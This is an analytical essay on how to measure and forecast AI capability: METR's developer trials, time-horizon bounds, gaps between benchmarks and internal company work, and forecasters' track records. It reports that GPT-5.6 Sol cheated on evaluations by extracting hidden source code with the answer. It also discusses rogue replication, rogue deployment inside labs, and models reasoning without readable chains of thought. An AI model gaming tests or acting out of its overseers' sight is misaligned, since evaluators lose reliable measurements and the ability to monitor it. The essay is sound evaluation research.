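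In August METR began a follow-up with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned, 47 new ones joined, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

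By then programmers had taken up agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and more of them refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some people declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants told METR that they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but only two with it.

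Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time by 10% on 70 of them and by 50% on the other 30, an average saving of 22%. If the developer submits only the 70, the trial will measure a 10% saving, however carefully METR randomises the tasks.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some evidence of this in METR's data. AI reduced the time taken by about 6% across all tasks, but by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. If the tasks developers withheld were more like the ones they expected AI to shorten, the trial missed some of the largest savings.

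Developers had also started running an agent on one task while working on another, which made it hard to measure the time each task took. Some left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. With an agent, developers chose different kinds of work and sometimes delivered a different quality of code, so saving hours no longer meant doing the same work in less time.

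METR thinks that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, partly because developers said so in interviews, and that its own figures probably understate the effect. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, and both of the later intervals include zero. The change from +19% to −18% doesn't measure how much the tools improved, because the pay, the choice of tasks and the developers' experience with AI also changed.

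Freezing the tools at their early-2025 versions would have kept the comparison cleaner, but by the end METR would have had a precise answer about software that few people still used. It would also have made the recruiting problem worse. METR is considering several other designs:

- Shorter, more intensive and perhaps better-paid trials should persuade more people to accept working without AI.
- Setting the tasks itself would stop developers from holding some back, but METR would no longer be studying the work they would have chosen.
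- Assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would also stop them from withholding single tasks. But more of them would refuse to join, and METR would need many more developers for the same precision.

### More ability from the same model

Sometimes testers learn to get better results from the same model, which shows that its earlier score understated what it could do. For example, changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

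Testers can look for such gains before they publish. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens for each attempt, the most it had ever allowed, and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. It also tried two other scaffolds. With one of them, OpenAI's Codex, the model's time horizon was under an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's scaffold. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a somewhat different kind of work. These checks make it less likely that METR missed an easy improvement, but they can't rule out a better setup that nobody had thought of.

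If a better setup does turn up, testers need to run the old model with it too. The invented tax benchmark shows why:

| Model | Original setup | Better setup |
|---|---|---|
| Alder 1 | 40 | 55 |
| Alder 2 | 55 | 80 |

The first and last scores alone show a gain of 40 returns, but not how much of it came from the new model. All four scores together show that Alder 2 adds 15 returns in the original setup and 25 in the better one. No single number describes the model's contribution, because Alder 2 makes better use of the tools.

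### A bound on the next six months

An evaluation of one model goes out of date when the developer releases the next. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR therefore tried to estimate an upper limit on what OpenAI's systems might be able to do within six months. It asked whether they could by then make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or acquire and defend enough resources to keep themselves running without human help (rogue replication). METR treats both as steps towards an AI takeover.

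METR started from the model's measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then drew many random samples from its data, each giving a plausible horizon for the model and a plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models. It moved the starting point back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model privately for that long, and projected each sample forward to April 2026. Only 2.5% of the samples exceeded 13 hours 25 minutes by then. Because other reasonable methods gave different answers, METR adopted a rounder limit of 20 hours instead.

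For comparison, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes that doubles every four months reaches 10 hours 48 minutes after eight months, which is about the six months and the 60 days combined. The rest of the margin allows for the possibility that the trend is faster or that the model was underestimated.

The conclusion that the risk was very low depended on several assumptions:

- OpenAI would make no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing.
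- The tests had not badly underestimated the model. METR relied here on its own checks and on OpenAI's statements that nobody had suppressed the model's abilities or kept back a much better way of using it.
- OpenAI's private models were not much further ahead than 60 days. METR chose this figure itself, and says that confidential information from OpenAI later supported the 20-hour limit.
- Agents do worse in messy real settings than on tests, so that a horizon below 20 hours overstates what they could do in practice.

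METR did not verify OpenAI's statements. It also noted that it had been making forecasts of this kind for only about eight months.

### Did the bound hold?

On the most direct reading, it did. Lee reports that METR's horizon estimate for GPT-5.2, which was released the month after the forecast, was half of Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. METR published no horizon for GPT-5.5, so the record has a gap towards the end of the six months.

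The next clue came about five weeks after the period ended, when METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. That model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Its horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
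|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The standard figure is below the bound, the other two are far above it, and METR considers none of the three robust. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice had changed the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, so METR had reasonably concluded that it didn't matter. The forecast therefore didn't account for a change in the model's propensities, and that change made the later measurement nearly useless for checking the forecast.

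The test had changed too. METR calculated the bound with its old suite but measured later models with the new one, which tends to give recent models longer horizons. The new suite raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%. Applying those increases to the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes would raise it to between about 15 and 21 hours. The new suite can't measure reliably above 16 hours, so it couldn't have shown whether a model had passed a bound in most of that range.

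In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. The forecast was about OpenAI, so it did not cover Anthropic's model. But anyone who had applied its worst case to the whole industry would have found it wrong, or nearly wrong, within six months.

The forecast was really about risk, and the evidence on risk is also mixed. METR did not think even GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. But according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they run on their own without people knowing. METR based this conclusion on an assessment it made in February and March, within the six months. Starting such a deployment is much easier than surviving outside the company against active opposition, which the forecast had called very unlikely.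 METR had also warned that its two threats did not cover sabotage within a developer. So the numerical bound may well have held while a related danger it did not cover became plausible.

### Designing a study that can survive change

Before the main runs, testers should record the exact checkpoint, scaffold, prompts, token limit and scoring rules, along with how they will treat cheating. This takes little work, but the runs take time and money. METR makes six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 runs, which should take a day but in practice takes one to two weeks. At METR's limit of 32 million tokens per run, they could use up to 32 billion tokens, which would cost $32,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million. A limit of 5 million tokens would reduce the maximum to $5,000 but could miss some of the system's abilities. Because the version is fixed, the results will describe an older system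 by the time they appear.

**Shared anchor items let researchers link one edition of a test to the next.** Each new edition should repeat some questions from the last one, unaltered and still secret. When METR moved to its new suite, it left 102 of the old 170 tasks unchanged. Anchors have to be moderately difficult for both older and newer models, so some must be hard when the test begins. Hard anchors are expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing five people would cost $40,000, and an anchor that leaks or saturates has to be replaced.

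**Running old models on new tests** shows how much of a change in results comes from the test. It adds another week or two for each model, and sometimes it is impossible. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for the new suite, partly because developers had withdrawn some and partly because the oldest would have needed a different scaffold. It ran two models, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks shortly before developers withdrew them. Testers should therefore run a model on whatever draft tasks they have as soon as its developer announces a withdrawal date.

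**Set an expiry date.** If capability grows at a known rate, simple arithmetic says how long a reassuring result should last:

months until expiry = D × log₂(T / h) − L

Here D is the doubling time in months, h is the highest plausible horizon today, T is the longest horizon that the evaluators have judged safe, and L is the developer's possible head start with private models. METR's figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were h = 350 minutes, T = 20 hours and L = 2 months. The result expires after about five months if the doubling time is four months, and after about ten if it is seven. A cautious evaluator would assume the shorter doubling time and repeat the work more than twice a year.

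An assessment can also expire when a model falls outside its scope. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to certain future models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the company specified which models these were. Extending a report this way avoids repeating the assessment for every small update, but someone, usually the developer, must decide whether each new model qualifies.

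A slow review can be nearly out of date by the time it is published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5 but covered the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A warning almost four months late is of limited use when time horizons double about every four months. METR now also assesses companies over set periods. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one such assessment for February to March 2026 and another for August to October.

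**Name the events that require an earlier retest.** A date can't anticipate a sudden change, so evaluators should agree beforehand on what would cancel a result. The cases above suggest these:

- The developer changes the checkpoint, the default settings or the safeguards, or reports a bug in them.
- A new scaffold or budget raises the score by more than the margin the conclusion allowed for.
- Any developer's model exceeds the forecast, even if the forecast covered only one company.
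- The developer makes an unusually large jump in computing or finds a much better training method.
- The treatment of cheating, or of a handful of tasks, changes the conclusion.
- Staff or users report a kind of failure that the tests don't cover.

Using this list mainly requires information from developers and time from evaluators. Outsiders can't see a private checkpoint or a planned increase in computing, so the developer has to tell them, and METR could not check what OpenAI told it in 2025. If the triggers are too sensitive, evaluators will also repeat their work for changes that turn out not to matter. Running a small set of anchor tasks within a day or two of each event could show which changes deserve another full evaluation.

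## Do benchmark trends carry over to real work?

Even a benchmark that stays fair and up to date covers only work that somebody could turn into a test. Suppose the tax benchmark supplies every document a return needs. In the accountant's office, 30% of clients send incomplete papers, and somebody has to notice what is missing and ask for it. Alder 4 gets 90% of returns right when the papers are complete and 20% when they aren't, so it gets 69% of the office's returns right. Its successor, Alder 5, gets 98% right when the papers are complete but is no better when they aren't. Failures therefore fall by four fifths on the benchmark, from 10% to 2%, but only from 31% to about 25% in the office.

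The benchmark trend in this example is correct, but it would badly mislead anyone who applied it to office work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the best-known charts of AI progress mislead in a similar way. Benchmark makers need tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, which favours tidy tasks over messy ones. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) also objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic.

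Naam could support the argument with data from inside AI companies. OpenAI had published success rates for tasks that its research staff gave to AI agents, and Google had released figures on internal use with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

### A 33-fold gap

Naam, a technology writer, compared the 80% horizon from agents' work inside a company with the one expected from benchmark scores.

METR did not measure the second kind. Naam inferred horizons for newer models from their scores on the Epoch index, using the past relationship between index scores and METR's horizons. Ho and colleagues published such a conversion for 50% horizons. By their figures, each gain of about four points on the current index doubles the horizon, so a small error in the score causes a large error in the estimated hours.

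The table shows how many times longer the expected 80% horizon was than the one inside each company.

| Source of the expected horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores, matched to each company's models | 33 | 41 |
| Index scores, best model on September 1, 2026 | 133 | 177 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | 111 | 114 |

Dividing the second row's inferred frontier horizon of 26.7 hours by 133 gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, and dividing it by 177 gives about 9 minutes at Google. If the first row uses the same internal figures, the matched models' expected horizons were between six and seven hours.

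The first row is the fairer comparison, because the second compares one company's results with the best model anyone had. The 26.7-hour figure is also a long extrapolation. Models' 50% horizons have usually been four to six times their 80% horizons, so this model should have an even chance of completing tasks that take a person three or four working weeks. According to Faisal's account of METR's November tests, recent models finished tasks of about one week.

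Naam also says the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than either the index or *AI 2027* implied.

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. The disagreement is about what this gap means.

### How OpenAI counted successes

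OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company made its first estimates, using sessions in which members of its research organisation, including managers and infrastructure staff, worked with coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several of these groups.

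This is not a random sample of research work, because staff chose what to give the agents. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome it could not determine. Those are probably the hardest to judge, so even the internal figures overrepresent checkable work.

The way people choose tasks for agents could also make the agents look worse than they are. As people come to trust agents, they give them harder work, and OpenAI reports a shift towards higher-level and longer tasks. The success rate can then stay level while the agents improve.

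Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Suppose agents and staff finish 60 of 100 such tasks, and somebody steps in during 35 of those. Counting only the tasks finished without help lowers the success rate from 60% to 25%. The lower figure is a cautious estimate of what the agents could do alone, because a person may step in to save time or change the request even when the agent would have succeeded.

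OpenAI announced in the same report that it had an automated "research intern", able to do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with a 12-minute horizon, because the horizon is for unaided agents that succeed four times in five, while the intern works under human direction and needs to succeed only some of the time.

A second report with the same main title, which OpenAI published on November 18, gave newer figures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the rates without human intervention for March and October. They are enough for a rough reconstruction of the internal horizon:

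| Month | 2–4 hour tasks | 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last two columns come from fitting METR's success curve to the two rates in each row. The fit treats all tasks in a group as the same length, about 2 hours 50 minutes for the first group and 5 hours 40 minutes for the second.

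The October result of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, but the 50% and 80% horizons grew at very different rates. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only a little slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, a doubling time of about 19 months.

The 50% horizon is also much better supported, because it lies close to the tasks in the data, while the 80% horizon depends on extrapolating the curve to tasks a tenth as long. If the October success rates were 47% and 34% instead of 46% and 35%, the 80% horizon would be 25 minutes, and if they were 45% and 36%, it would be 9 minutes. The same changes would move the 50% horizon only between about 2 hours and 2 hours 25 minutes. Success rates for shorter tasks would make the 80% estimate more reliable.

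Choosing the 80% horizon also makes the gap look larger. The matched models' expected 50% horizons would be roughly 26 to 40 hours, or 12 to 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table. That gap is still large, but it is at most about half of Naam's.

### Could the gap be an illusion?

Naam responds to three objections, starting with the choice of index. Converting one benchmark scale to another adds error, but ordinary errors in the index are too small to explain a 33-fold gap. At about four points per doubling, a model's score would have to be more than 20 points too high to explain the gap, and 20 points is most of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The conversion could be further off, because METR had few tasks long enough to check it.

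METR and OpenAI measure human time differently, and this may matter more. METR times people who are new to a task, and on a few repairs to METR's own software, these newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as its staff. OpenAI estimates how long "a human" would take, which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) takes to mean OpenAI's researchers. If the estimates describe people who already know the code, a task that OpenAI counts as 12 minutes might take one to three and a half hours by METR's measure, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between two- and seven-fold. It isn't clear that the ratio from METR's few repairs applies to research at OpenAI, but the possible correction is far larger than any plausible error in the index.

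A uniform error in METR's human times, like the one ErnestScribbler modelled, would also change the size of Naam's gap but not whether it is widening.

A second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, offers some support for this. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's scores have since risen faster than OpenAI's, and its models have become the frontier.

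Anthropic's lead could help explain why the ratio is 133 with the best model and only 33 with matched models. It can't explain the 33, because that figure compares OpenAI's results with the scores of OpenAI's own models. A stronger version of the objection would be that Anthropic's models do more useful work at the same benchmark score. Naam points out that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and criticises it for redacting the most informative evidence from METR's assessment of the company. This is a good argument for disclosure, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's gap is smaller.

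The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible. An employee may ask an agent to fix a fault in another team's system, or to use data it has no permission to read. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length.

If 15% of the requests in the October figures were impossible, the 80% horizon on the possible ones would be about 34 minutes instead of 16, which would roughly halve the gap. To find the real share, someone would have to give a sample of the failed requests to skilled people. A failure should still count against the agent if a skilled colleague would have rescued the task by asking a question.

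Even a correct ratio of horizons is a poor measure of how much ability an agent lacks. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get more difficult between those that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, a slight improvement in an agent could raise its horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and cut the ratio from 33 to 13.

### Work without quick feedback

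The main reason to expect benchmark trends to overstate progress on some work is that tasks that are easy to test are also easy to train on. Developers can give a model far more practice when a program can score each attempt than when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

METR (2026) reports that in mid-2026, agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks, but were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an adversary. METR drew on eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

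METR has since used such tasks to assess new models. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) gave the model the sunlight task, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and a test of conceptual argument. These two tests only supplemented METR's main evidence, which included Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and scores on 212 benchmarks. Conventional tests are still much easier to run in large numbers.

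For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Press accounts obscured this improvement by saying that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, which makes the work sound like a complete failure rather than weak but improving.

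In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so a test like this depends on the quality of the human judgements behind it. *TASTE*, the test of research proposals, had the same problem. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Automated checks can also miss important errors. The Decoder describes projects in which scientists used coding agents to modernise research software. People set the goals and decided how to validate the results, and the agents wrote the code. The agents' mistakes included calculations that used more computing power than necessary and a correction factor with the wrong scale, and plausible test results were not enough to show that the code was right. In one project, much of the judgement went into a test setup with separate training and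 validation data, which a researcher built before asking GPT-5.5 to speed up the genome assembler hifiasm.

Quick feedback doesn't explain everything, though. In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second group as core software engineering, an area where models have had a lot of practice. Programs can test such code, so agents can get feedback on it. These tasks may be harder because an agent has to know more about the rest of the system, or because they are longer.

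### A constant discount, a widening gap or different tasks

Suppose that real work always makes a horizon shorter by the same factor, k:

internal horizon = k × benchmark horizon

If k, the ratio of the horizon on work inside the company to the benchmark horizon, stays at 1/33, both horizons have the same doubling time and the company work is about five doublings behind. At METR's recent doubling times of 3.6 to 4.3 months, that is a delay of 18 to 22 months. The benchmark trend would then be a good guide to how fast agents are improving, but it would overstate what they can do today. If k is shrinking, the trend also overstates the pace of improvement.

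It is unclear from OpenAI's figures which is happening. At METR's doubling times, benchmark horizons would have grown by a factor of 3.1 to 3.9 between March and October. The implied 50% horizon inside OpenAI grew by a factor of 2.6, so the gap widened by 20% to 50%. The estimate is crude enough that this could still be a constant discount. The gap between the 80% horizons grew two- or threefold, which supports Naam, but a one-point change in the October rates could raise OpenAI's implied 80% horizon by about half or cut it by nearly half.

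k may also appear to change because the work has changed. At the rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference code, agents given equal numbers of each task succeed 52% of the time overall. If staff later give them three coding tasks for every monitoring task, the overall rate falls to 38.5%, although the agents are no worse at either. Grouping tasks by length doesn't remove this problem, because an hour of monitoring and an hour of coding are different work.

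The discount probably differs between kinds of work, so any single k is an average over whatever tasks people happened to delegate. The strongest evidence for this is the spread between 25% and 79%. It also fits METR's contrast between rebuilding programs and exercising judgement. A widening average gap could still be real for an employer whose work is mostly tasks on which agents improve slowly.

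Success on tasks may not speed up a whole project either. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers' token use had risen by about 900% since July and that lines of code per contributor had also risen steeply, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast. But experiments also need computing power, which OpenAI names as a limit on research, and better experiments could speed up progress even if researchers don't run more of them. The figures are better evidence that code and tokens are poor measures of research output.

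To distinguish between the explanations, a company could draw a random sample of real requests, including abandoned ones and those with uncertain outcomes, and save the files and tools each one needed. It could then run old and new models on the same requests without human intervention. Experts would judge the results without knowing which model produced them. The company would also run the same models, with the same scaffold, on METR's tasks, and measure how long people with similar experience take to complete both sets.

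If the discount is constant, the two horizons should rise together from one model to the next, at both 50% and 80%. If the gap is widening, the internal horizon should rise more slowly, even on the same requests. If the mix of tasks explains the change, the extra gap should mostly disappear when the mix is held fixed, and the discount should differ between kinds of work.

Saved requests would lose some of the messiness of real work, because a model could not ask a colleague a question or discover that the goal had changed. A company could test how an agent handles that messiness by randomly assigning new requests to the agent alone or to the agent with help, although people in METR's developer trial held back work when they disliked the conditions. Agents working alone could also do damage before anyone noticed, so the company would have to limit this part of the study to tasks where it could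 undo mistakes.

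## How well have forecasts of the frontier done?

Forecasts about real work are hard to check because they depend on companies publishing figures like OpenAI's, and people disagree about what those figures mean. Most forecasters predict benchmark results instead. They extend a trend, allow for a change in the trend, work from the computing power used in training, or collect expert opinions.

### Extending a trend

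The simplest method assumes that the time horizon will keep doubling at its recent rate:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(elapsed time ÷ doubling time)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. A year later, the frontier horizon would be about 39 hours if it doubled every seven months, as METR first estimated, or about 121 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate.

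The starting point is uncertain too. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. After one year, the slow rate from the bottom of the interval gives 17 hours, and the fast rate from the top gives 665. The starting point matters more than the doubling time over one year, but over three years the choice between the two doubling times changes the answer by a factor of 29.

METR also found that, for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, exponential growth fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because growth has not slowed yet and small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons not to fit such a curve, but they don't show that growth will continue.

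### Allowing for a bend

Forecasters can test a method with a backtest, which hides later results and checks how well the method would have predicted them. Ho and colleagues did this with their scale, which combines many benchmarks. They extended the trend from September 2024, and the forecast was slightly too low for the models of the following year.

They had deliberately picked a difficult cut-off date, when reasoning models were just arriving. Every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model. A small error under those conditions is encouraging for forecasts a year ahead, although it is only one test.

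It is harder to notice a bend while it is happening. Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which progress suddenly became twice as fast, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated histories without any change, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up, and the method never misses a real speed-up. After an alarm, the probability is

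0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38) ≈ 40%

So even after the alarm, it is more likely than not that nothing has changed.

### Working from computing power

A trend line can't say what would happen if developers stopped building larger data centres. For that, a forecaster needs a model of what causes progress. Ho and colleagues use

C = k ln F + b

- C is capability on their scale.
- F is the amount of computation used in training.
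- k sets how much capability rises with computation.
- b stands for the quality of the algorithms, and rises as researchers find better methods.

They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation Meta used the same training recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by about 0.297 a year. If training computation also grows fourfold each year, the expected gain is

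0.168 × ln 4 + 0.297 ≈ 0.53 units a year

This is close to the 0.55 units a year that they observed. If computation stopped growing, the rate would fall to 0.297 units a year. By their conversion, time horizons would then double about every seven and a half months instead of every four.

But the inputs are very uncertain. The estimated yearly reduction in the computation needed to reach a given capability ranges from none to a factor of 50, depending on which Llama generation is used to calculate k. For most closed models, forecasters also have to guess F.

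### Asking experts

Large surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about distant milestones. Sarma and colleagues report a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. That milestone also requires employers to adopt the machines, but adoption seems unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap. Different wordings of the same question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

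Forecasts about the next year can be checked once the year is over. In December 2024 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, filled in a survey from the forecasting group Sage that asked for predictions about the end of 2025. It had five questions about benchmarks, four about OpenAI's risk categories, and one each about revenue and public concern. Cotra overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3, a week after Cotra had answered.

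The bigger miss was on revenue. Cotra expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $17 billion a year, but Sage's figure was $30.5 billion. Part of this error may come from the 2024 baseline. Cotra multiplied Sage's baseline of $4.5 billion by a growth factor, but another estimate put the baseline at $6.4 billion. The same growth factor would then have given about $24 billion.

### Too fast, then too slow

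Some forecasters expected a large jump in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had thought it plausible that horizons would reach eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt judged that progress had been somewhat faster than its historical rate but without very large jumps, and lowered the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

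The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. Commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, compared GPT-5 with the scenario's steepest curve, on which the doubling time keeps shrinking. That curve predicted an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The scenario also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a coding test, by the end of August, when the best score was 75%. GPT-5.2, released in December, had a 50% horizon of about six hours. At the usual ratio between the two measures, its 80% horizon would have been an hour to an hour and a half.

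Forecasters who extended the long-run trend made the opposite error and predicted progress that was too slow. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* shows that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max all reached their time horizons one to three months earlier than a doubling every seven months would predict. The gap later grew. METR's report on GPT-5 gives o3, released in April 2025, a time horizon of 92 minutes. Doubling every seven months from there would have given about 4 hours by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours.

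Greenblatt's revised forecast has also been too slow so far. In it, horizons double about every 170 days and reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, that rate gives about 11 hours by September 2026. Faisal reports that in METR's November tests, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours.

In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher in case the faster recent trend was real. Seven weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra called the January forecast "much too conservative" and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could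 still measure them.

The table below gives each forecast's error in doublings, or log₂(outcome ÷ forecast), so that being wrong by a factor of two counts the same at any length. The 40-hour outcomes are rough.

| Forecast | Expected horizon | Outcome so far | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's fast scenario for 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.8 doublings too fast |
| *AI 2027*, steepest curve (80% horizon) | 4 hours by end of 2025 | 1 to 1.5 hours | 1.4 to 2 too fast |
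| Seven-month trend from o3 | 4 hours by February 2026 | 12 hours | 1.6 too slow |
| Greenblatt's 170-day trend from GPT-5 | 11 hours by September 2026 | 40 hours | 1.8 too slow |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by end of 2026 | 40 hours | 0.7 too slow |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours by end of 2026 | 40 hours | At least 1.3 too fast |

People who extended an older, slower trend guessed too low, and people who expected a leap guessed too high. Cotra's January forecast was the closest in the table, though Cotra disowned it within two months. An outcome of 40 hours would fall exactly on the January forecast's 80th percentile, which would not be a serious failure, since one outcome in five should land at or above that point. The March guess could still come true, because the year isn't over and OpenAI has released a stronger model since GPT-6 Astra.

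A faster trend would have done better. Two weeks after Cotra's January forecast, METR published its doubling time of 4.3 months. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's horizon at that rate gives about 40 hours at the end of 2026. But the right trend is easier to pick in hindsight. In August 2025, Greenblatt had doubling-time estimates of 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer run, and the data also fitted a single jump at o3 followed by a return to the old pace.

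Forecasts of the Epoch index were also too low. Ho and colleagues projected growth of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On the published index's scale, that growth would take the frontier from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 166 in November 2026, or 170 at the top of the interval. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 169. GPT-6.2 Astra's reported score is 174. The comparison is approximate because Epoch refits old scores, but the interval was probably too narrow for a forecast anyway. It covers uncertainty about the past rate but not the possibility that the rate will change.

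### Reasoning that nobody can read

A forecast about a different kind of horizon seems to have been far too low. *Think Fast* measured how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning, which matters because developers read that reasoning to check what a model is planning. It put GPT-5.5's horizon at 3 minutes, and its median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. In September 2026, the same team tested GPT-6 Astra and estimated its horizon at 15 to 40 minutes.

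That estimate relied partly on assumed scores, because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the team's 37 benchmarks and there were too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail. The standard fit, which uses the 31 short-answer benchmarks, gave two and a half hours, with an interval that extended beyond the suite's longest tasks. The team then added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, and got 19 minutes. Dropping the benchmarks that could no longer separate strong answers from weak ones gave 9 minutes.

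A commenter objected that Astra might well solve some of those longer tasks, and said only that its horizon was probably above 8 minutes. All these figures are past the 7-minute mark. But Astra's horizons on the 16 benchmarks that still gave usable results ranged from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours, and the middle of that range was only 2 or 3 minutes. A sceptic could use that figure to argue that the forecast hasn't failed yet.

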